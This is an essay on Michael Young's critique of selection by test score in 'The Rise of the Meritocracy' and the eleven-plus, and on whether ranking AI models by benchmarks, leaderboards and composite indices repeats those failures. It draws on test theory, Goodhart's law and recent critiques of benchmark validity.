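# Michael Young's critique of selection by test scores, and whether ranking AI systems by benchmarks repeats its failures

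## How the eleven-plus selected children and how benchmarks select AI systems

The eleven-plus was a set of tests that most children in England and Wales took in their last year of primary school, from the mid-1940s until local authorities dropped it, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. The result determined which kind of secondary school a child entered. Most children went to either a grammar school, which offered an academic course leading towards university and the professions, or a secondary modern, which took the majority. The sociologist Michael Young had this selection in mind when he published *The Rise of the Meritocracy* in 1958, a satire on a Britain that sorts its people by measured ability. AI developers and their customers now compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scores help developers decide which model to release and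 customers decide which one to pay for.

### The Tripartite System

Before the Second World War, most children stayed in elementary schools until they left at fourteen. Grammar schools charged fees. According to *Secondary education for all* (2023), published by Comprehensive Future, a group that campaigns against selection, most grammar schools were not very selective, and parents who could afford the modest fees could usually get their child in. Children from elementary schools were already taking an examination at about eleven to compete for free or subsidised places, before the postwar system made the test famous.

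The Board of Education's *Spens Report* (1938), written by a committee under Will Spens, sets out the psychological case for sorting everyone at that age. The committee relied for its account of mental development on a memorandum by Cyril Burt, then the leading British authority on intelligence testing. Burt and other witnesses held that a single factor, "general intelligence", enters into everything a child thinks, says or does. They also held that tests can measure it approximately and that one can usually predict its final level very early "with some degree of accuracy".

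The committee's argument for different kinds of schooling was partly arithmetical. It assumed that the ratio of a child's mental age to their actual age stayed roughly constant. Mental age is the age at which an average child does equally well on the tests, so a four-year-old who performs like a three-year-old has a ratio of 0.75. If the ratio holds, the child will perform like a six-year-old at eight and like a nine-year-old at twelve, so the gap grows from one year to two and then three. The committee concluded that by eleven, sorting children into different classes would no longer be enough, and they needed different types of education.

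This argument has a gap, because the committee conceded that early prediction worked only for general intelligence and failed for the specific aptitudes and interests that would distinguish a future engineer from a future classicist. The committee also thought the eleven-plus could identify only the children who certainly belonged in a grammar school and those who certainly did not. The first group was to fill only about half the competitive places. Authorities were to fill the rest from a middle group, using interviews and other evidence, and schools were to review every child's placing at about thirteen. The committee suggested a working figure for grammar school entry of 15% of the age group in elementary schools, slightly above the 13.7% admitted in 1936–37.

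Five years later a second committee, under the former headmaster Sir Cyril Norwood, recommended the same three types of school but relied much less on psychology. The Secondary School Examinations Council's *Norwood Report* (1943) describes one kind of pupil who loves learning for its own sake, another whose gifts lie in applied science or applied art, and a third who deals more easily with concrete things than with ideas. The committee thought it unnecessary to ask whether these were real psychological types because, it wrote, the groupings "have in fact established themselves" in educational experience. This is close to circular, since that experience came from schools that had already divided children in roughly this way. The third group also had to include children who had not yet shown any particular leaning, so it seems to have been partly a category for children who did not fit the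 other two.

The selection method that Norwood's committee proposed, though, was less like the later eleven-plus than the committee's reputation suggests. It put the primary school teacher's judgement first, supported by a record of the child's development over several years. Intelligence tests were an optional supplement, to be used with "full consciousness of their experimental nature". Children would then spend about two years in a "Lower School", where the curriculum would be largely the same in all three types of school, before a fresh review at thirteen. The committee said it wanted to avoid a "snap judgement dependent upon performance in an examination".

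The House of Commons Library's *Grammar schools in England* (2023) traces the Tripartite System to the interpretation of the UK Parliament's *Education Act 1944*. The Act does not mention three types of school. Section 8 requires local authorities to provide enough schools, with enough variety of teaching, for pupils of "different ages, abilities, and aptitudes", and another section abolishes fees in the schools that authorities maintain. Many people attribute the system to the Act itself, as Bolton (2017) does in *Grammar School Statistics*, an earlier paper from the same library.

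The three types of school were introduced through administrative decisions. *Secondary education after 1944* describes official circulars that advised authorities to plan for all three, although the Labour Party's 1945 conference had asked for schools that combined them under one roof wherever possible. The Ministry of Education withdrew a 1945 pamphlet after protests that it took the division for granted. Under pressure from its officials, the ministry then restated the policy in *The New Secondary Education* (Wilkinson, 1947), a pamphlet by the Labour minister Ellen Wilkinson. In a later Commons debate, one member still described selection at ten or eleven as a system "never planned nor consciously approved" (Hansard, 1955).

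The tests varied from one local authority to another. A typical eleven-plus had a paper in arithmetic, an essay or other English paper, and a general reasoning paper similar to an intelligence test. Officially, nobody passed or failed, because the result only showed which type of school would suit the child. That description depended on there being three types of school to choose from, but most places had only two.

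In 1950 technical schools had 74,384 pupils, about one for every seven of the 503,008 in grammar schools. Technical Education Matters' *Technical and Secondary Technical Schools* (2011) blames the low number on the cost of workshops and laboratories, the shortage of specialist staff, and the Ministry's limits on building costs. Recruiting pupils was also difficult. A speaker in Hansard (1946) complained that grammar schools took the ablest children at eleven, and that heads had little reason to give up promising pupils at thirteen because their salaries now depended partly on how many pupils over fifteen they kept. According to Schools Week's *What happened to the old technical schools*, several technical schools had become grammar schools before the end of the 1960s.

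In 1965, 25% of pupils in state secondary schools attended a grammar school. The share was just under 38% in 1947, but that figure is misleading because, as Bolton explains, most grammar schools already existed and could fill at once, while the rest of the secondary sector took years to expand. The proportion of eleven-year-olds who won a place in 1965 must have been somewhat lower than 25%, since grammar school pupils stayed on longer than others and so made up a larger share of all pupils. It also differed a good deal between regions.

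A child who missed a place normally went to a secondary modern. In the early years these schools did not enter pupils for any national examination, and most pupils left at fifteen. Few of them taught for A-levels, the examinations that universities ask for, and only 318 secondary modern pupils sat A-levels in 1963. Both committees had wanted the different schools to have equal conditions, but the education historian Derek Gillard wrote in his notes to *The Norwood Report* that the secondary moderns were "very much the poor relation" (Gillard, 2007).

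Selection affected children into adult life, but its effects differed between girls and boys. The House of Commons Library summarises research from 2014 on children near the eleven-plus borderline. For girls, a grammar school place led to almost an extra year of full-time education and raised gross income by 20%. Boys with a place gained more than a year of education and doubled their chance of a degree, but it had not raised their income by the age of fifty, possibly because some had given up an apprenticeship for academic study.

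Comprehensive schools, which take children of all abilities, began as local experiments and numbered only about a hundred in 1959. In 1965 a Labour government issued Circular 10/65, asking local authorities to reorganise on comprehensive lines but not legally compelling them to. The Conservatives withdrew the request in 1970 and Labour restored it in 1974, but grammar schools kept closing regardless. Bolton counts 1,298 grammar schools at the peak in 1964 and 261 in 1979, with the fastest decline between 1971 and 1978. Wales lost its last one in 1988. England still has 163, which taught 5.3% of state secondary pupils in January 2022. Around 100,000 children sit the eleven-plus each year, according to Comprehensive Future's *Facts and figures about grammar schools*.

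### How a benchmark score comes about

To run a benchmark, a tester connects a model to software that presents the tasks one by one, collects the responses and grades them. For a mathematics question, the software may only compare the final answer with a key. For programming, it runs the model's code against tests that correct code should pass. Open-ended work such as a legal memo needs a human judge, or more often a second AI model working from a marking guide. The simplest score is the percentage of tasks solved.

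That percentage depends on both the model and the test setup, which includes the prompts, tools and software around the model, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. A pupil's arithmetic mark would also depend on whether calculators were allowed. Chance affects the score too. If a model can solve 70% of all tasks of some kind, and a tester draws 500 of them at random, the score will fall between about 66% and 74% in 95% of such draws. A two-point lead on a benchmark of that size is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

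ARC-AGI-3, a current benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, places a model in small game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, by benchmark score or by users' votes. Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, is the best-known example of the second sort. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with a method close to the one used for chess players. On the usual scale, a model with rating $R_A$ should beat a model with rating $R_B$ with probability

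$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A system with a 100-point lead over another therefore wins about 64% of the votes between them, leaving ties aside. The rating measures what the site's visitors prefer, and their votes are not checked against an answer key.

A composite index combines several benchmark scores into one number. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, which covers areas such as coding, scientific reasoning and multi-step work with tools. In its simplest form, an index is a weighted average, $I = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots$, where each $s$ is a score and the weights $w$ add up to one. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice can decide the ranking. Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 60 in science, and model B scores 66 and 76. With equal weights, B leads 71 to 70. If coding counts for 60% of the index,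 A leads 72 to 70.

### From training run to purchase

AI laboratories use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model long before the public sees any scores. A laboratory may spend weeks or months training a new general-purpose model, saving copies along the way. It may also try different mixtures of training data and different methods for the final stages, in which the model learns to follow instructions and use tools. This can leave engineers with dozens of versions, too many to study closely, so they run all of them on public and internal benchmarks and continue with the best scorers. Those versions are selected partly for quality and partly for luck. If twenty versions are equally good and chance moves each score by a typical two points, the top one will on average appear nearly four points better than it is.

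Managers next decide whether to release the model. They want to know whether it improves on its predecessor and holds up against competitors, and they base much of that judgment on benchmark results, along with cost, speed and the impressions of staff who have used it. Large developers also test for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. A high score on these tests counts against the model and can oblige the company to add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model. The eleven-plus had no comparable test.

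When a laboratory announces a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's scores with those of earlier models and rivals. The laboratory chooses which benchmarks to include and, at least for its own model, how to set up the tests. Independent testers then run the model themselves, and leaderboards add it within days or weeks.

The customer makes the final choice. A bank that wants a model to answer staff questions about its internal rules may start with a leaderboard or an index, narrow the list to three or four candidates, and compare prices. A careful buyer will then test these on a few hundred of its own past cases, in effect building a small private benchmark, while a less careful one takes the top-ranked model or whatever its existing supplier offers. People disagree about how much published scores determine which models are used.

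### Reliability, validity and Goodhart's law

Psychologists and statisticians developed most of the vocabulary for judging tests while testing schoolchildren and recruits, and it applies to machines with little change.

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated. If a child comes near the top on Monday and in the middle on an equivalent paper on Thursday, having learned and forgotten nothing in between, the test is unreliable. The usual measure is the correlation between two sittings, which is 1 when every candidate keeps the same relative position and 0 when the first result doesn't help predict the second. An AI model could be retested on the same tasks, since many models' answers vary from run to run, or on new tasks of the same kind.

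A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how far a test measures the quality it is said to measure. An arithmetic paper full of long written problems partly tests reading, and a slow reader who is good with numbers will do badly on it every time. In AI, the problem is worst when a benchmark is named after a broad quality such as "reasoning" but its tasks all take one narrow form.

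People who select candidates may care more about what a test predicts than about what it measures. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later performance that matters, such as whether children with higher eleven-plus marks did better in examinations at sixteen, or whether models with higher scores on a coding benchmark save working programmers more time. Reliability limits predictive validity because, in the standard theory of tests, the correlation between a score and any later outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.81 can therefore reach a correlation of at most 0.9. Most tests fall well short of their limit because later performance also depends on many other things.

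Selection by test scores assumes that people don't train specifically for the test. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. If primary schools drill children in the puzzles of the eleven-plus reasoning paper, the children's marks rise but they reason no better than before.

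The School Certificate was an examination that grammar school pupils took at about sixteen. Its founders' principle was that it should follow the curriculum, but twenty years later, in 1938, the Board of Education's Spens committee found that it dominated what schools taught, partly because employers and universities had come to rely on it. AI developers have the same reason to train their systems for benchmarks that customers watch, and they can do so far more quickly than a school can change its timetable.

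## What Young argued against selection by test score

*The Rise of the Meritocracy* (Young, 1958) tells the history of Britain from 1870 to 2033 through an invented sociologist writing in the autumn of 2033. That May, rioters gutted the Ministry of Education, someone tried to kill the chairman of the Trades Union Congress, and domestic servants walked out of their jobs. The Populists, a movement led by women from the elite, have called a general strike for the following May. The sociologist thinks the protesters' complaints are nonsense but wants his own class to understand them, so he proudly explains how Britain learned to find its cleverest people and put them in charge.

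### The narrator and the irony

This narrator tells nearly all of the book, and Young makes him a snob. He calls most of his fellow citizens stupid without embarrassment and regards their docility as one of the system's achievements. At the end he predicts a few days' strike and a week of disturbances, which the police will easily put down. He plans to check this by going to hear the speeches at Peterloo, the site in Manchester where cavalry charged a crowd of reformers in 1819. In a footnote, his publishers report that he died there before he could correct the proofs, and add that "the failings of sociology are as illuminating as its successes."

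The sociologist Christopher Jencks, in *The Cult of Efficiency*, compares Young's book with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Both writers carry an ideal of their time to its logical conclusion, Huxley with happiness and Young with efficiency. Jencks finds Young's attack subtler and points out that the book's fictitious author sides with the intelligentsia.

Young is hard to quote because he writes through a satirical narrator. When the narrator praises intelligence tests, Young usually means the praise to count against them. Young's own view is clearer where the narrator makes an awkward concession, such as that "every selection of one is a rejection of many", or quotes opponents at length to ridicule them. But Young makes fun of the opponents too, so even they don't simply speak for him. The more fashionable Populists, for example, attend meetings in extravagant clothes, under the slogan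 that everyone can achieve beauty.

The firmest evidence is *Down with meritocracy* (Young, 2001), a newspaper article he published under his own name at 85. In it, he called the book a satire "meant to be a warning" and complained that the prime minister, Tony Blair, had adopted the word "meritocracy" without seeing the danger. Young did not object to tests in general. In 1957, a year before the book came out, he founded the Consumers' Association, whose magazine *Which?* tests household goods and publishes the comparisons.

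Civil and Himsworth, in *Meritocracy*, describe Young's book as one of Britain's most influential political texts and also as widely misunderstood. Some of the confusion is over attribution. People often credit Young with the remark that the Tripartite System involved "an obsession with quantification, test-scoring, and qualifications", but the source they cite is the *Fontana Dictionary of Modern Thought* (1988, p. 521), which published those words thirty years after his book. The phrase is still a fair enough summary of what he was mocking.

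### Crude tests and accurate tests

Young's book argues that selection in the 1950s was crude and made bad mistakes, and also that accurate selection would do more harm. Readers easily confuse these two arguments, but better tests answer the first and make the second more serious.

The narrator himself argues that selection was crude. He quotes the Spens Report on early prediction and comments, "That is true now; it was not true then." Children who failed at eleven had a second chance in theory but seldom in practice, so "late developers were too late". A child whose ability appeared at fourteen was lucky to transfer out of a secondary modern, and most stayed there and kept the same label for life. The narrator calls this "a cruel injustice for the individual and a shocking waste for society". He despises comprehensive schools but grants that they did a little good by letting children move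 between streams.

Young's narrator thinks the sorting is right and objects only that the system missed some talent, so his remedy is more testing. In his Britain, psychologists eventually test children at seven, nine, eleven, thirteen and fifteen. Adults can apply for another test every five years at a Regional Centre for Adult Education. If they do better, officials destroy the old National Intelligence card and issue a new one, so that no employer or fiancée will learn of the lower score. The narrator also mentions "berserkers", who score 140 at some times and 90 at others, and treats the swings as a psychological disturbance that therapy can cure.

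In Young's story, the great advance comes in 1989 with Pamela, a computer whose IQ is always 100. On an ordinary intelligence test, 100 is the average score of the people used to standardise it, so its meaning shifts if the population changes. Pamela's score gives the country a fixed standard, and examiners try every question on the machine before they send the papers to schools. The narrator explains that a common unit became possible once people realised that a machine's "intelligence" could be tested and scored as a human brain's could. Young had therefore already imagined a computer taking intelligence tests in 1958, although in his story its score is used as the standard for measuring people.

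Pamela solves a calibration problem but can't show whether the questions measure anything worth selecting for. The narrator is satisfied because high scorers go on to do well. He adds in a footnote that the scores also correlate with driving ability, colour blindness and sexual attraction.

In Young's story, psychologists can reliably forecast adult intelligence at age nine in 2000, at four in 2015 and at three in 2020. A Nobel laureate called Dr Charles then shows that one can predict a child's intelligence from that of its ancestors. He works first with rats, and a national test of three-year-olds later confirms his theory. Eugenics House, which keeps the national intelligence records, has data on four generations, so officials can make the forecast before the child is born.

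Each improvement in testing removes a reason for giving people another chance. If a test at fifteen can identify late developers and the age at which their ability will emerge, officials need only tag them and wait. The Regional Centres then have no purpose except, as their organisers argue, to give hope to people with low scores. Some teachers defend the common primary school in the same way. They want everyone to keep pretending that tests are not reliable at age three, because children will stop trying "when they know that no effort will prove the psychologist wrong". The narrator admits that this argument is strong, though it means keeping schools open to all to preserve a hope that the experts know is false.

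Accurate tests also deprive people of an excuse that protected their self-respect. Under the old, unfair system, a workman could tell himself that with a proper chance he would have been a doctor or a government minister. The narrator regards this as an illusion that injustice allowed people to keep. In his own day, people who have failed test after test "cannot any longer pretend", and a man at the bottom has "no ready buttress for his self-regard". Collini's *Snakes and Ladders* (2021) describes life in the book as "an enlarged version of the eleven-plus". It explains that people who think they are victims of discrimination or corruption may be angry, but they can keep their self-respect and sometimes even gain some. People who lose under rules that everybody accepts don't have that consolation.

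Young's argument depends on the losers accepting the test as a verdict on their worth, and in his story they do. The narrator explains that the lower classes no longer have values of their own to set against those of the elite. Because they share the elite's standard, they can complain only about how officials applied it. An accurate test of one quality would do much less damage in a society that also honoured others.

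The argument is also a guess about psychology, and a satire can't supply evidence for it. The narrator's footnotes even include some evidence against it, from a real 1947 report on neurosis among factory workers by Russell Fraser for the Industrial Health Research Board. Fraser found more neurosis among women whose jobs required either more or less skill than suited their intelligence. If that holds more widely, accurate placement spares some people distress while humiliating others.

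Anyone who accepts the argument against accuracy has to decide whether to prefer bad tests. The narrator accuses moderate socialists of the 1950s of secretly preferring them. They couldn't openly ask for inefficient selection, he writes, but they were glad whenever it missed able children. The radicals in the book avoid this position by objecting to what the test measures rather than to its accuracy.

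### The five claims

Young's critique contains five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The measure is narrow. Society uses a score for one useful quality as a judgement on the whole person.
2. The measure errs, and its verdict sticks.
3. Money and effort flow to the trait that the test measures.
4. The winners entrench themselves and the standard by which they won.
5. The rejected lose their dignity and the people who could have spoken for them.

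The narrowness begins with the definition of merit. For a long time, the narrator recalls, "merit" was a respectable name for promoting one's relatives. Trade unions preferred promotion by seniority, because anyone can count years of service. Intelligence tests broke the deadlock once government centres, which workers trusted more than their employers, began to run them. The centres couldn't measure how hard a person worked, so employers added time-and-motion studies, and a Dr Roskill extended these to mental work. The result is the formula

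$$I + E = M,$$

or intelligence plus effort equals merit. "The lazy genius is not one", the narrator comments.

Like a composite index published without its weights, the formula gives no relative weights for IQ and effort. If merit were simply their sum, a very hard worker with a middling IQ could outrank a brilliant idler, and how often this happened would depend on the units employers used to measure effort. But the narrator's elite has a minimum IQ of 125, which about one person in twenty exceeds, and he reports that by about 1990 every adult above that level belonged to the elite. This rule excludes a hard worker with an IQ of 115 and admits the lazy genius whom the formula was meant to exclude. Once psychologists can make their forecast before a child is born, effort no longer counts at all.

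Early in the twenty-first century, a group of agitators asks why Britain values this one kind of ability so highly. They say that when warriors governed the country, the great man was the great fighter, and that landowners and manufacturers in their turn looked down on everyone unlike themselves. Britain now exists to expand its economy, they argue, so it judges people by the "iron measure" of how much they add to production, and "intelligence" is its name for the ability to do so. They trace this measure to a century of wars and threats of war, in which governments prized whatever skills increased military strength. They think the idea of intelligence itself reflects what the country's rulers happened to need, which goes further than the usual complaint that a test misses some of a person's intelligence.

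In 2009 a local group in the Technicians Party, as the Labour Party now calls itself, turns these ideas into the Chelsea Manifesto. The group wants a society with "plural values", in which people judge one another by kindliness, courage, imagination and sympathy as well as by intelligence and occupation. They argue that classes would then be impossible, because nobody could say whether a scientist ranked above a porter who was an admirable father, or a civil servant who won prizes above a lorry driver who grew fine roses. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If people differ in several qualities and nobody has agreed how to weight them, there is no single way to rank those people.

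The Manifesto also redefines equality of opportunity as an equal chance for everyone to develop his or her own capacities, rather than the old ideal of an equal chance to rise "in the light of any mathematical measure". It calls for replacing the hierarchy of schools with common schools that mix different children and have enough good teachers to attend to each of them. The narrator quotes its last paragraph as a curiosity. When he finds that the Manifesto was written by admirers of the Victorian critic Matthew Arnold, who wanted culture to do away with classes, he exclaims "Oh God, oh Galton!", because in his society Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, has become a sort of saint.

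Young shared the Manifesto's diagnosis, though we can't assume he endorsed its whole programme. In 2001 he wrote that schools and universities sort people according to "education's narrow band of values". The Manifesto is weakest on how to choose people for particular jobs. A hospital with two applicants for a surgeon's post has to choose one, and skill at growing roses, which the Manifesto values, doesn't help it decide.

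The claim about error concerns both how often a test picks the wrong person and how hard the mistake is to undo. In the schools of the 1950s, the two problems made each other worse, because a child in a secondary modern followed a different curriculum and so fell further behind the children who had passed. The five-yearly retests deal with the second problem for a while, but officials have to destroy the old cards, which suggests that employers would otherwise keep judging people by outdated scores. In 2001 Young added that people whom schools have "branded" are more vulnerable to unemployment later.

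The claim about money and effort is an inference. It rests on things that the narrator praises and that Young evidently expects his readers to find excessive. The narrator celebrates the rise in education spending from 2.7% of national product in 1953 to 6.1% in 1982, most of it for more and better teachers. He thinks it scandalous that until 1972 England spent more per head on children with disabilities and delinquents than on brilliant children. There was not enough money for everyone, he says, and "it did not matter so much about the secondary modern schools". He sets out the result for the year 1989:

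| Type of school | Pupils' IQ | Pupils per teacher | Teachers' IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educationally subnormal | 50–80 | 25 | 100–105 |
| Secondary modern | 81–115 | 20 | 105–110 |
| Secondary grammar | 116–180 | 10 | 135–180 |
| Boarding grammar | 125–180 | 8 | 135–180 |

A pupil who scores 116 instead of 115 therefore goes to a school with half as many pupils per teacher, where the teachers' IQs are at least 25 points higher, even though no intelligence test is accurate to one point.

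The state also pays grammar school pupils a "learning wage" so that they won't leave early for a job. At first it equals what young people earn in industry. The British Union of Grammar School Attenders then protests against "the injustice of equality", and from 1972 the wage is 60% higher than industrial earnings. After 2005 the yearly gains from rising productivity go mainly into higher education and the upkeep of its graduates, while a technician's basic income rises only with prices. People respond to these rewards with private effort. The narrator mentions crammers who coach people for IQ tests, and ambitious children who press their parents to study for a better classification.

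A defender could argue that spending heavily on finding and training intelligent people makes economic sense if intelligence is the scarce resource on which the country's output depends. The spending is excessive only if other abilities would have repaid the money better, or if the test misses much of what makes people productive. The claim about investment therefore depends partly on the claim that the test is narrow. Overinvestment also differs from score inflation, in which marks rise but ability does not. The grammar schools in the book may well produce better physicists, but the children in classes of twenty lose out.

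The tests help turn the winners into a hereditary class. The narrator says that at the start of the First World War, every social class had its share of clever people, because few of them could rise out of the class they were born into. Selection then moved the clever upwards, they married one another, and a growing share of clever children were born at the top. He reports that "the élite is on the way to becoming hereditary". A right-wing faction of the Conservatives wants to finish the process by guaranteeing the elite's children a privileged education.

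The narrator, who still believes in open competition, objects that the children of clever parents are on average less clever than their parents. He cites the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who in 1953 put the average IQ of the higher professional class at about 150 and that of its children at slightly above 120. For the class below, the figures were about 130 and 115. Since the general average is 100, the children keep only about 40% to 50% of their parents' advantage, and the average child from the top class falls short of the 125 that the elite requires. A family can therefore keep its place for long only by luck or by getting round the test. Some parents in the book buy clever babies from the lower classes on a black market. Others hope for a treatment that will raise the intelligence of their unborn children, and the narrator thinks it obvious that the elite should decide who receives it.

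The elite also controls the standard by which people are selected. By convention, the minister of education comes from the House of Lords, now a chamber of eminent people whom the system has selected, so those who did well on the measure run the schools that apply it. Young made the same point in 2001, writing that the new class largely controls the means by which it reproduces itself.

Selection takes away the people who would have led the rejected, leaving them without spokesmen. Among children who left school for manual jobs in the 1940s, the narrator says, one in twenty had an IQ above 120. The figure was one in fifty in the 1950s and one in a thousand by the 1970s. To show how much union leaders have improved, he compares the real Ernest Bevin unfavourably with the fictional Lord Wiffen. Bevin, a farm labourer's son, left school at eleven, drove a dray, led the country's largest union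 and became foreign secretary at 64. Wiffen, a spinner's son, went to Cambridge on a scholarship and entered a union as its deputy research officer. His IQ has been recorded at every stage, from 120 in primary school to 104 at the age of 76, when he is an assistant lecturer at a technical college.

In 2001 Young used Bevin as an example again, this time without irony. He compared the Labour cabinet of 1945, in which former errand boys and miners held high office, with the Blair cabinet, which he thought consisted largely of members of the meritocracy. He wrote that poor people no longer had leaders of their own to represent them and that many had stopped voting. He also thought that no underclass had ever been left so "morally naked".

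The comparison of cabinets is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause. Unions and heavy industry, which had given men like Bevin their political training, also shrank between 1945 and 2001. Young also assumes that clever children who leave the working class stop speaking for it. Some surely do, but neither the book nor the article gives evidence of how such people behave once they have power.

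### What Young accepted, and an objection to the satire

In his 2001 article, Young thought it "good sense to appoint individual people to jobs on their merit", but he opposed letting people with merit "of a particular kind" harden into a class that has no room for anyone else. He would presumably have accepted a hospital testing surgeons on surgery. The harm begins when one general score stays with a person from school to work and determines their pay, power and respect as well as their job. Young wanted higher income taxes on the rich and stronger local government, in which ordinary people could learn the business of politics. He also asked Blair to drop the word "meritocracy" or at least admit to its drawbacks.

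By then Young no longer controlled how the word "meritocracy" was used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he is traditionally credited with coining it, although the sociologist Alan Fox had used it in a socialist journal in 1956. Littler, who has traced its history, finds that Fox and Young both used it disparagingly and that the American sociologist Daniel Bell took it up with approval in the 1970s. Young's narrator has a theory that this "unpleasant term" came from small Labour Party journals in the 1960s.

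Ansgar Allen, a philosopher of education, builds an objection on this reversal in *Michael Young's The Rise of the Meritocracy: A Philosophical Critique* (2011). He argues that the satire does little to weaken the appeal of a meritocratic society for twenty-first-century readers, because the principles of education and administrative justice behind meritocracy have changed since 1958. This is a serious criticism of the book as a warning. Readers today can find the intelligence cards, the eugenics and the servants repulsive and still want a fairer contest with better tests, which they may not recognise as a milder kind of meritocracy.

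The objection weakens the five claims less, because a satire can fail to persuade and still be right about what selection does. But it is a reason not to apply them unchanged to other institutions. Young drew them from a system in which one public authority tested nearly every child at the same age and controlled the schools where children were placed based on their results. Some of the claims may not hold where several testers compete or where the people choosing can ignore the scores.

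## The case that AI benchmarks repeat the failures of intelligence testing

Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that benchmarks have inherited the faults of intelligence tests, but they compare benchmarks with IQ testing in general and don't draw on Young's book. Searches of the web and of research papers found nobody who compares AI benchmarks with *The Rise of the Meritocracy*. The chapter with the most similar title, *Artificial Intelligence and the Rise of the Meritocracy* (2020), is about IQ and artificial minds in the philosophy and science fiction of the 1970s. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) bases its critique of benchmarks on the work of a different Young, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. The philosopher Stephen Cave comes closest to linking the eleven-plus with AI. His essay *Intelligence* (2017) begins with his memories of the test, but its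 theme is how people have used intelligence to justify domination.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) give the fullest version of the comparison in *Making Intelligence*. They compare the tests themselves and leave aside whether machines think as people do. IQ tests and benchmarks both set standard tasks, score performance on them and sometimes combine the weighted results into an overall ranking. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that designers of both kinds of test make ethical choices that look technical, and that AI researchers can learn from the trouble this caused in psychology.

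### Intelligence as a thick concept

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates something. Calling someone open-minded, for example, describes how they respond to new evidence and also praises them. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, had already argued that intelligence is a thick concept, and traced its use to justify hierarchies from Aristotle's defence of slavery to the eugenics movement. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li infer that no fact about minds can settle which abilities count as intelligence, because people who disagree about this partly disagree about what to value.

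In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to *g*, the "general intelligence" of the Spens Report. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores across a set of tests. Psychologists could define "intelligence" simply as *g* and use statistics to decide where it begins and ends.

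Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this helps at only one level. Below *g* are families of abilities such as working memory, and below those are single tasks such as repeating a string of digits. Researchers still disagree about how many families there are and what to call them. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also mention an old worry that *g* changes with the choice of tests. That seems less serious, since versions of *g* from different sets of tests can correlate above 0.95. But even if *g* were perfectly stable, a government would still have to decide how much to reward it. The sociologist A. H. Halsey saw this in the grammar schools, and wrote in *Intelligence and Ideology* that once a test has separated the "men of gold" from the rest, their unequal treatment "may be justified in the name of equality of opportunity".

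Critics sometimes overstate the case against *g*. Watters, in *Intelligence Testing Regimes and Theatrics*, describes AI benchmarking as a continuation of intelligence testing and its talk of merit, and calls the *g* factor "utterly discredited". But the correlations behind *g* are among the better-replicated findings in psychology. The remaining disputes are about what causes them and what anyone should do about them.

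### Choosing the tasks

The designers of an IQ test choose its tasks, which can be of up to fifteen kinds, from vocabulary to visual puzzles. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first such test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help. Cave points out that Binet did not design it for fine rankings. American psychologists then turned it into a measure of innate ability. Lewis Terman, who published the best-known revision in 1916, expected the results to confirm that educated white men belonged at the top. The historian Daniel Kevles, quoted in The Psychologist, wrote that eugenicists "identified human worth with the qualities they presumed themselves to possess".

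The AI example is GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks intended to measure progress towards general language understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) reports that GLUE's makers gathered about thirty proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed them down partly by dropping tasks with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. The chosen tasks reflected what language researchers found interesting at the time and could easily obtain. GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, averages eight tasks into one score, so its makers also decided that all eight matter equally.

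GLUE's makers had no aim comparable to Terman's. The two cases are alike only in that a convenient or congenial set of tasks was given a much grander name. Sometimes later researchers supply the name, as with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. The makers of a harder version described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measuring "general intelligence". *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that the creators of the three had never claimed this.

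Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li prefer HELM's approach. HELM is a benchmark whose makers openly choose tasks for their social importance. It includes the detection of toxic language, for example, and reports several measures besides accuracy. Its makers accept that this makes it harder to rank models in a single order. A choice of tasks can depend on values and still be a good one, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li don't claim otherwise. They think that once designers have decided which abilities matter, a model's performance should be judged only on evidence.

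### Choosing which kind of validity counts

Besides construct and predictive validity, people can ask whether a test's results agree with those of other tests of the same trait, or whether they carry over from the examination room to ordinary life. A test may do well in one respect and badly in another, so its makers have to decide which matters most.

Defenders of IQ tests usually emphasise that scores predict school results, occupation, health and length of life. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept these correlations but point out that researchers pick these outcomes because people care about them. If an education authority judges its eleven-plus by later examination results, it has already decided that the purpose of schools is to prepare pupils for examinations.

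For a long time, machine learning researchers trained a model on one part of a dataset and tested it on the rest. This checks whether the model works on new examples from the same source, but a system that recognises objects in one collection of photographs may still fail on a customer's. The method suits today's language models less well because they train on text from much of the web, but their developers still have to decide what a score should agree with or predict.

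In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by label, meaning the quality each was supposed to measure. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less closely with a knowledge benchmark. But capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label, and safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly.

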